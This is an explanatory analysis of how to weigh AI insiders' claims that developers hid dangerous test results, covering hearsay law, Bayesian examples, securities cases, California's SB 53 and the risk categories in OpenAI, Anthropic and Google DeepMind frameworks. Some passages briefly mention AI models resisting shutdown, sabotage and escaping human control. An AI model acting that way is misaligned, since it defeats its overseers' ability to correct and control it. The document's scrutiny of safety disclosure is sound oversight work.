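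| Does anyone confirm it? | Someone who saw the evidence separately | Someone who heard it from the insider |
| What is the motive? | The insider loses by speaking | The insider gains money or revenge |
| How does the company reply? | It attacks only the insider | It explains what happened to the result |

Specific claims are valuable because the company can disprove them if they are false. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, complained that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper approval. Microsoft denied it at first, but later acknowledged that small tests had used an early version of GPT-4 without the required safety review. If he had said only that Microsoft was reckless, the company would have had nothing definite to check or correct.

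An insider may have access to a test but not to the decision about it, or the reverse. An engineer may know exactly what a model did but not what the chief executive heard about it. A communications employee may have watched executives delete a paragraph from the system card without understanding it. Together, these two could say far more about concealment than two engineers who had watched the same test.

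Firsthand knowledge matters less when anyone can check the reasoning. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, never worked for the fraudster Bernard Madoff, but he warned the SEC for years that Madoff's reported returns were practically impossible. His evidence was mostly arithmetic and public information, and he was right. Markopolos was an exception among the 30 well-known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied. At least 90% of them were employees of the organization they reported, and at least 90% knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. Those figures can't show how often well-informed insiders are right, because the sample contains only successful cases.

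An insider's motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it can't settle whether the claim is true. An employee who hates the company may hand over a genuine test log, but might leave out a later log that explains it. Some insiders also took part in the wrongdoing they report. Beri and Baker found that 20–33% of the whistleblowers in their sample were complicit. Such people may try to shift the blame, but they often know better than anyone else how the wrongdoing worked.

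A company's silence is weak evidence against it, because privacy, security or a possible lawsuit may keep it from answering. Such reasons could explain why OpenAI refused to describe its case against three dismissed researchers. A detailed denial deserves more weight, especially if the company makes it to investors or a regulator, who could punish it for lying. But even a direct denial can be wrong, as it was in the Bing case, perhaps because the spokesperson asked the wrong team.

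### Insiders' accounts in court

Courts often see claims from unnamed insiders in lawsuits by investors who say a company misled them. A 1995 federal law usually prevents these investors from demanding the company's documents until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. They therefore depend heavily on former employees, whom the complaint identifies only by job or number.

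In Zucco Partners v. Digimarc (2009), investors accused a maker of driver's licenses of manipulating its accounts and relied on several confidential witnesses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a complaint must describe such witnesses in enough detail to show that they are reliable and have personal knowledge. Their statements must also indicate deliberate or seriously reckless deception. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit, partly because some of the witnesses were not in a position to know what they alleged and many were repeating hearsay. It treated secondhand accounts as a reason to doubt a witness's reliability, but did not rule them out entirely.

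An AI engineer who said that "everyone knew" a model was dangerous would probably fail this test, while one who ran the cyberattack tests in May and presented the results to the executive who approved the system card would probably pass. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Tellabs v. Makor (2007), the complaint would still have to make deception at least as plausible as any innocent explanation.

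Judges have good reason to be careful with witnesses they cannot question. In City of Livonia v. Boeing (2013), investors claimed that Boeing had hidden failed tests of its 787 airliner. They relied on a confidential source they described as a Boeing engineer with direct access to the results. He turned out to have worked for a contractor, and he denied much of what the complaint said he had told them. An appeals court upheld the dismissal and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider penalties against the investors' lawyers.

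If a case goes to trial, the rules on *hearsay* also matter. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it says. Courts usually exclude it because nobody could cross-examine the speaker when they said it. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts a company's own statements when its opponent uses them against it. These include anything an employee said, while employed there, about a matter within the scope of their job, even without the company's permission.

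If a safety engineer wrote to a colleague that a model had crossed the cyberattack threshold, an investor suing the company could generally use the message as evidence against it in federal court. The investor could not use a blog post on the same basis if the engineer wrote it a week after resigning. The engineer could still testify in person about what they had seen, and could repeat what an executive had told them at work if the subject fell within the executive's job.

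A statement can meet this rule and still be poor evidence. In Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center (1978), a wildlife center employee who had not seen the incident left the center's president a note saying that a wolf had bitten a child. A federal appeals court held that the jury should have heard about the note because the rule does not require personal knowledge. A court might likewise admit a message in which an AI employee repeated an office rumor, and the jury would then have to decide how much weight to give it.

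California's rule is narrower. Under section 1222 of the state's Evidence Code, an employee's statement counts against the company only if the company had authorized that person, usually a senior employee, to speak for it on the subject. If the state attorney general sued a developer under SB 53 in a California court, an ordinary engineer's message might not qualify. A routine test log might still qualify as a business record. The attorney general could also use the engineer's message to prove that an executive had received a warning, but not that the warning was correct. That use is not hearsay, and it could be very useful in a concealment case, which depends heavily on what executives knew.

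### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule is a way of working out how much a new piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its simplest form:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change a reader's confidence in the claim.

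Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a developer concealed a dangerous test result. A former engineer then recalls seeing the result, and the investigator obtains an internal report that matches the engineer's account. Later, a second former employee comes forward, but knows only what the engineer said over lunch.

| Evidence | Chance if the company concealed the result | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
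|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 1 to 9 | 10.0% |
| The engineer's recollection | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25.0% |
| The matching report | 40% | 2% | 20 | 20 to 3 | 87.0% |
| The second employee | 84% | 80% | 1.05 | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |

The engineer's recollection makes concealment more likely, but the claim is still probably false, because people misremember and misunderstand tests. The report is much stronger evidence, because an honest company would seldom have one that matched the engineer's account so well. After seeing it, the investigator could find the claim proved by a preponderance of the evidence, though a judge might not find the evidence clear and convincing.

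The second employee's account adds almost no evidence, because they heard the story from the engineer at lunch and could repeat it whether or not it was true. It helps slightly by showing that the engineer was already telling the story before any dispute with the company. If the second employee had instead watched the test separately, and their account had a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability would have risen to about 95%.

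Treating a repeated story as independent evidence distorts an investigator's estimate most when there is no document. In this example, the engineer's recollection and the colleague's account together justify a probability of about 26%, but an investigator who treated them as independent would arrive at 50%. News stories about AI companies often cite the number of anonymous sources, but if ten sources all read the same alarming message, the strength of their combined evidence is closer to that of one independent witness than to that of ten.

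The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If the investigator had begun at 1%, the recollection and the report would have raised the probability only to about 38%. Nobody has measured how often AI developers conceal dangerous results, so two sensible people could start from different estimates and reach different conclusions from the same evidence. They might still agree on which piece of evidence should change their estimates most.

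A missing document is only weak evidence against an insider's claim if few true claims come with one. If 40% of true claims came with a document, as in the table, its absence would lower the probability that the claim is true from 25% to about 17%. But an AI employee may have signed a strict confidentiality agreement and may fear being sued for copying a file. If only 5% of true claims and almost no false ones came with a document, its absence would barely change the estimate. Demanding the company's own copy is a much better test for investigators who have the power to do so.

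### What is known about tips in finance

Nobody has published a comparable record of how many of AI insiders' claims turned out to be true. The best evidence comes from finance, where researchers have mostly measured how useful whistleblowers are and know less about how often they are right.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who revealed them. Employees revealed about 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. But the study began with cases that had already become public, so it cannot show how many tips were false.

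*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call et al., 2018) compared federal cases with and without an employee whistleblower. Regulators began proceedings sooner in cases with one. After adjustment for other differences, penalties for companies in those cases averaged roughly $90 million more, and prison sentences for executives averaged about two years longer. Whistleblowers may have supplied better evidence, but employees may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have brought heavier penalties anyway.

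The SEC made 47 awards in its 2024 fiscal year and received roughly 25,000 tips, but the ratio is a poor measure of how many tips were accurate. Two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips, and most of the awards relate to tips from earlier years. An accurate tip can also lead to a fine too small to qualify for an award.

Figures from companies' internal hotlines are a more direct measure. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of employers, has found in recent years that employers substantiate a little over 40% of the reports they investigate, and a smaller share of the anonymous ones. Many of these reports concern harassment or other personnel matters. The employer also decides which reports count as substantiated, so the real share could be higher or lower, and the figure is weak evidence about reports that accuse top executives.

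These results are most relevant to AI employees who report something that has already happened, such as a skipped test or an altered system card. An investigator can check such a claim against records, as in a fraud case. Even then, experts may disagree about whether a test result crossed a threshold, whereas accountants have long-established rules for deciding whether a company has misstated its revenue.

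The accuracy of past fraud whistleblowers is hardly relevant to forecasts about AI. An employee who says that AI will escape human control within five years may know more than the public about current models, but has no record of similar events to learn from. Nobody can check the forecast until the five years have passed, and the employee may have made no earlier forecasts by which to judge their reliability.

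### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon's warning, the most widely read by an AI insider in 2026, was mostly a forecast. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8 in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

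He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that he told the New York City Council in October that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path.

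According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a particular danger. His admission makes him more credible, since someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic could have left it out. It also means his warning is very weak evidence of concealment, because a researcher with his views might have written the same posts about a company that had published every test result.

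In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no screenshots, emails or specific examples for the public and regulators to act on. She quoted another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed no non-public information about either company. This criticism is fair if the question is whether Anthropic concealed something, but less fair as an answer to Coxon's argument that the companies are taking an unacceptable risk, which he can make without secret documents. Forlini also thought Coxon's example might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

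Coxon's motives look fairly good. He gave up money by resigning two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic. The Associated Press notes that skeptics suspect the industry's talk of extinction is marketing. Coxon told Axios that he still had equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if a rival suffered, but he had criticized OpenAI at least as harshly. His access is weaker support for his claim because he worked on training rather than safety research and was at Anthropic only briefly, as the blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob*.

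Anthropic's reply dealt more with openness than with the race. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company said it had always been open about both the benefits and the "unprecedented risks" of AI. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, and said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace releases. This reasonably answered any suggestion that Anthropic had hidden the general danger, but it did not settle whether the company should be building such models at all.

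Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", in remarks quoted by paddo. He had also said that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Both remarks came after Coxon's posts, so on their own they cannot show that Anthropic had been open beforehand. But in 2023 Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

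By late October, Anthropic was warning investors too. Its filing for its first public share offering mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One of the risks is that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which is close to what Coxon had said.

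One of Coxon's claims was about the present, and an investigator could check it. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Coxon said he had heard these people himself, so this was firsthand testimony, but he gave no names, dates or exact words. Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, offered some support when he wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Amodei also offered some in a remark that CBS News used in its headline, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei: "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*, though an accusation against a whole industry doesn't identify a false statement by any one company.

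To claim concealment, Coxon would have to pair a private remark with a public one that contradicts it. For example, an executive might have told colleagues that the chance of extinction was 20%, then told investors a week later that the company considered it practically impossible. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Supreme Court explained that even an opinion in a share registration can be false if the speaker does not hold it. An executive who only used a calmer tone in a television interview would be much harder to accuse of concealment.

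Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him, which is good evidence of what they believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, although he told readers the risk from current models was low. An investor could try to use Hubinger's post against Anthropic in federal court, because he was still an employee and the subject was close to his job. Marks said he was speaking in a personal capacity. That would not necessarily keep his post out of federal court, but it would probably matter more under California's rule, which requires authority to speak for the company. Coxon had already resigned, so he would have to testify himself.

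Their agreement is weaker evidence that the danger is as great as they think. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so their opinions are not independent. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The survey asked different questions and did not limit its forecasts to a decade. But most respondents had never seen Anthropic's internal tests, so someone could reach an estimate of around 10% without secret knowledge.

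Anthropic's public warnings would not defeat a different insider's claim that the company had concealed a specific problem. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+, and did not immediately tell the public. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in general terms that such problems could happen. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue, because warning of a possible problem can mislead people if the problem has already occurred. An Anthropic employee who could prove that executives had hidden a particular dangerous test result might likewise have a strong claim, despite the company's 93 pages of risk factors.

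## Testing a claim of concealment against published risk categories

Developers now publish enough about the dangers they test for that anyone can check an insider's accusation against the company's own documents. Suppose an engineer claims that a developer hid its model's skill at cyberattacks. The developer may have published the result the engineer describes, a figure that contradicts it, or nothing on the subject. Comparing the claim with the documents can establish whether the events the engineer describes would amount to concealment, but not whether they happened.

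### The comparison step by step

1. Fix the date on which the company made the statement, or missed the deadline, that the insider complains of.
2. Collect the safety framework, system card and other public statements in force on that date.
3. Match the alleged fact to a risk category and, if possible, to a threshold.
4. Establish what the company knew by that date, and who knew it.
5. Compare the fact with what the company had published.
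6. Look for innocent explanations for any difference.

The date matters because companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its main safety policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The company keeps the old versions online, some with the changes marked, and Google DeepMind keeps a dated list of its four versions. Dates on web pages can still mislead. Google DeepMind (2025) describes changes from April 2026 in a blog post dated September 22, 2025, so a reader who relies on the post's date could place them nearly seven months too early.

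Some documents are slightly out of date when they are published. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A test run in the week before publication could therefore be missing from the report without anyone having hidden it.

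Matching a fact to a threshold also takes care. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn early that a model may be approaching a critical level. An engineer who sees a model set off an alert has seen something important, but the model may still be well short of the critical level. In that case Google may adjust the alert.

The best evidence of what the company knew is a message reporting the test result to the person who wrote or approved the public statement. If only a junior tester had seen the result, the company may have published something false without anyone lying.

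### Five possible results

| Result | What the company had published | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | The fact itself, or something equally alarming | The company did not conceal it, though it may have acted recklessly |
| Disclosed only as a possibility | A warning that something could happen, when it already had | Probably a half-truth, if the company knew and the event was important |
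| Contradicted | A statement that conflicts with the fact | The statement was wrong, and it was concealment if the company knew |
| Outside every category | A framework that doesn't mention this kind of danger | The framework has a gap, but concealment requires some other duty or misleading statement |
| In a category later removed or rewritten | A category that appears in one version but not in another | Nothing until the investigator knows which version applied |

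OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, is an example of disclosure. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in the model, which it had not yet released. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company believed that Astra met the critical threshold. An employee who leaked that conclusion on September 2 would have told the public nothing new. But a disclosure does not excuse earlier statements. If OpenAI had known in June that Astra might have critical abilities and denied it in July, the denial would still have been false despite the August announcement.

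Companies sometimes disclose their own failures too. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

A company that tracks a danger but does not disclose a known instance of it often falls into the second row of the table, because its framework describes the danger as a future possibility. The accusation is stronger if the company has also published a system card that appears to cover all its results.

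Insiders may often find dangers outside every published risk category. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 frameworks they studied scored near zero on plans to identify unknown risks, because the frameworks concentrate on risks the companies have already listed. For example, the risk that a model will give hospital patients the wrong doses fits none of the main categories at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If the developer had advertised the model as safe for hospitals, an investigator should compare the insider's evidence with the advertisement instead.

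### An invented case

Orrery is an invented company that counts as a large frontier developer. Its engineer has the following evidence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Version 4 of Orrery's framework takes effect. A model crosses the cyberattack threshold if it breaks into at least 60% of 50 well-defended test networks without human help. Orrery must then tighten its safeguards before release. |
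| April 10 | A new model breaks into 33 of the 50 networks (66%). |
| April 14 | The engineer emails this result to the head of safety, who approves system cards. |
| May 2 | Orrery releases the model without new safeguards. The system card gives a score of 21 out of 50 (42%) and places the model below the threshold. |
| June 1 | Version 5 of the framework raises the threshold to 75%. |

In July the engineer tells the state attorney general that Orrery hid the result. Version 4 applies because it was in force on May 2, when Orrery published the card. The company may point out that 66% is below the current threshold, but that threshold doesn't apply to a card published a month before the change. The result belongs in the cyberattack category, and the person who approved the card had received it. The internal score is above version 4's threshold and the published score is below it, so the engineer's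 evidence contradicts the card.

Orrery could still have an innocent explanation. Perhaps someone had left default passwords on several test networks, and the model scored 42% after staff corrected the mistake. Whether that would explain the card depends on when Orrery ran the second test. If it was in April, the card was probably accurate, although mentioning the first test would have been more candid. A test run in July, after the engineer complained, can't explain what the company published in May.

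The two scores could also come from different versions of the model. The version Orrery sells might refuse many requests to attack a network, while the engineer may have tested one without those refusals. Whether Orrery concealed a risk then depends on which version its framework required staff to test. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. Under a rule like that, 66% would be the relevant score, and publishing only 42% would be misleading.

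Chance is a weaker excuse, because two identical tests would produce scores as far apart as 66% and 42% only about 2% of the time. With only 50 networks, a score of 66% is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 78%, so Orrery could honestly doubt that the model had crossed the 60% threshold. But it could have published both scores and explained them.

Small changes to the story would produce the other results. If Orrery had reported 66% in the card, it would have disclosed the danger. If it had given no score and warned that its models "may one day" cross the threshold, it would have presented a past event as a possibility. If the engineer had found that the model was good at manipulating voters, and version 4 had no category for voter manipulation, the finding would have been outside the framework. And if Orrery had deleted its cyberattack category on April 20, six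 days after the engineer's email, the investigator would want to know who had proposed the change and why.

### Why a published category cuts both ways

Orrery could hardly argue that the 66% score was too trivial to mention, because its own framework made any score of 60% or more a reason to delay the release. A published risk category is good evidence that the company considered that danger important. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is one of those it tracks, so if OpenAI knew of a result above the threshold and didn't disclose it, that would support a claim of concealment.

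Under the same category, OpenAI's framework has explained since April 2025 how models could automate cyberattacks and carry them out on a larger scale, so an insider who claimed that the company had hidden the general danger of AI-assisted hacking would be wrong. To show concealment, the insider would have to identify something more specific, such as a particular model's result on a particular date.

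Some risk categories are weaker evidence of what a company believed. A developer may add one because a regulator expects it or because its rivals have. The European Union's code of practice, for instance, requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. A company that lists manipulation for that reason might think the danger is minor, so its silence about a worrying test result would be less suspicious. It would still have to follow any procedure it had published.

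### What SB 53 adds

In California, a company can break the law if what it publishes doesn't match what it knows. Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it may do in the system card.

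SB 53 also forbids any frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" claims about how much catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The wording does not limit the ban to official documents, so an answer to a journalist could presumably break it. The ban does not cover silence, but a company that says nothing may have failed to publish a required summary or report an incident.

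There is an exception if the company both acted in good faith and said something that was reasonable at the time. If Orrery's head of safety had forgotten the engineer's email and sincerely believed the 42% score, the statement might have been honest, but a court could find it unreasonable to approve the card without checking.

This exception covers only statements. SB 53 has no similar exception for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the developer could owe a penalty for an honest mistake. The amount depends on how serious the violation was.

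Companies may redact the documents they publish under this section when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and must keep the full text for five years. A redaction that is marked and honestly explained is therefore not concealment. A company that removed a bad result without marking the redaction would have a much weaker defense. An investigator who obtained the full text could check whether a company's explanation for a redaction was true.

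Employees can help enforce these rules by reporting violations to the government. LawAI says the violations they may report include changing a framework without publishing a justification. Such a report would be useful if a company quietly dropped a risk category after a bad test result.

SB 53 is less useful when the danger falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk. That definition probably doesn't cover a false statement about a model's ability to manipulate voters. But if the company's framework covers manipulation and the company falsely claims to have followed that part, it may break the separate rule against misleading people about compliance.

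### Warnings about events that have already happened

Investors have sued companies over half-truths for decades, usually under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud. In several of these cases, a company warned that something harmful might happen when it already had.

The 2021 Alphabet case concerned what the company told investors after Google found the Google+ flaw in March 2018. According to the investors, Google's lawyers warned senior executives that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet said in its April and July quarterly reports that the risks described in its last annual report had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit held that this assurance could mislead investors because it referred them back to the old warnings. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

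Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Investors sued, alleging that the company already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that its warnings concerned harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that this part of the suit could continue, holding that a company can mislead investors by calling an event hypothetical after it has happened, even if nobody yet knows how much damage it will do. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

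Other courts may be less sympathetic to investors. In Bondali v. Yum! Brands (2015), which concerned the safety of chicken sold by KFC in China, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk warnings describe the future and that a reasonable investor would not take them as reports on the present. That reasoning fits many routine warnings, but it is less convincing when a company specifically states that nothing has changed, as Alphabet did.

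In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a *pure omission*, in which a company says nothing on a subject and its silence makes no other statement misleading. Macquarie Infrastructure, which owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, had not told investors about a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel that threatened demand for storage. Investors can still sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

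An AI developer that has never discussed a danger is in a similar position to Macquarie. Once it publishes a category, a threshold and a reassuring score, an investor can argue that the developer has told only half the truth. The investor would still have to show that the statement was connected with buying or selling shares, that the missing fact would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and that the company intended to mislead or was seriously reckless.

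These cases would apply directly to Anthropic's filing for its first public share offering. If one of Anthropic's models had already outpaced its safety measures when the company warned investors that this might happen, the warning would resemble Alphabet's, because it would describe an existing problem as a future one. No public evidence shows that any model had done so. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, must already be careful about how it describes AI risks in its quarterly reports.

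A share offering also exposes a company to a stricter rule. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares under a registration statement can sue the company if the statement was materially false or misleading, or left out a material fact the law required. They don't have to prove that the company knew. The Supreme Court noted in the Macquarie case that Section 11, unlike Rule 10b-5(b), covers some pure omissions. An Anthropic employee with evidence of a hidden test result could therefore help investors who bought shares in the offering, even without a message showing what executives knew.

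### The categories at three companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary safety framework and a separate one for legal compliance. OpenAI's voluntary framework is its Preparedness Framework, and it wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Anthropic's voluntary framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. For SB 53, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it summarizes in an announcement. Google DeepMind uses one framework.

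| Danger | OpenAI, voluntary (April 2025) | OpenAI, for compliance | Anthropic, voluntary (July 2026) | Anthropic, for compliance | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Three tiers | Two thresholds | Covered | One critical level and one lower level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Covered, but still under research | No threshold | Covered | Grouped with chemical and biological weapons |
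| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | Three tiers | No threshold | Covered | One critical level |
| Manipulation | Removed | Covered, but without tiers | No threshold | Not in the summary | One exploratory critical level |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds | Part of loss of control | One threshold | Not in the summary | Two critical levels |
| Loss of control or sabotage | Under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One threshold | Covered | One lower level |

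Checking a claim against only one document could easily give the wrong result. If an engineer accused Anthropic of hiding a cyberattack test, the danger would seem to fall outside every category in the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, but the compliance framework covers it. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" there in the ordinary sense and addresses SB 53's definition separately.

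OpenAI's two documents set different thresholds for severity of harm. The voluntary document covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The compliance document includes incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee who reports a danger to a few hundred people might therefore find support only in the compliance document.

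OpenAI's promises about the most dangerous models also differ between the documents. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if a model reached the critical cyberattack threshold, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The compliance document describes its highest cyberattack tier in almost the same words but includes no promise to halt. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI could therefore break its voluntary promise without clearly breaking SB 53's rule that a company must follow its framework. A lawyer might argue that the rule also covers the voluntary promise, because the compliance document says the two documents work together. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have kept the promise, that could also be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

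The Astra case shows why the exact version of the framework matters. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI predicted that it would update the document again before any model reached a critical level. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. An insider who claimed that OpenAI had ignored its promise to halt would need to know which version applied on the day OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, and whether the company had specified the safeguards by then.

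Persuasion is the clearest example of a risk category that later changed. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked whether models could change people's beliefs, and it allowed the release only of models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. By April 2025, recent models had reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI removed the category that month, explaining that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would continue to ban political manipulation in its usage rules and investigate misuse.

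Five months later Google did the opposite and added a category for harmful manipulation, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI has since put manipulation back in its compliance document, but it calls its approach exploratory and prefers to look for misuse after release.

Suppose an insider has an OpenAI test showing that a model was extremely persuasive. If the company ran the test in March 2025 and published a lower rating that month, the result would contradict the rating under the first framework. If it ran the test that June and published nothing, the result could not be compared with a persuasion rating, because the category no longer existed. OpenAI removed the category openly and gave reasons, so the removal was not itself concealment. The removal would look much worse if a document showed that executives had seen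 a "high" result the week before and dropped the category to avoid publishing it.

Anthropic has also changed what it promises. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone. An insider who complains today that Anthropic did not pause may have found a serious danger, even if the company did not break a promise.

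On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Critics could reasonably object to the timing, but Anthropic had published the change, so the weaker protection was not a secret.

Google's latest update to its Frontier Safety Framework added levels below the critical ones to catch significant but less severe risks, which gives insiders more to compare a result with. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. It doesn't promise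 to tell the public, so an employee who complained that Google had kept such a result from the public would need to point to another duty to disclose it or to a misleading statement.

### Limits of the comparison

Companies choose their own risk categories, so they have much control over what counts as a contradiction. If a developer never mentions manipulation, an insider with evidence of manipulation has very little to compare it with. SB 53 requires large developers to cover catastrophic risks but lets them set the thresholds.

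Vague thresholds cause a similar problem. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their documents often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Google's critical level for cyberattacks, for example, depends on whether a model gives enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale", so two honest experts could see the same test and disagree about whether the model had reached that level. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more specific. It includes a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. That would still be hard to measure, but an employee would at least know what to look for.

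Even a precise score may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets scores that indicate a model may have crossed one, but it makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An insider who cites a high score would need to show that the company had no good reason to discount it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework under SB 53, and the dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about how to read such a framework.

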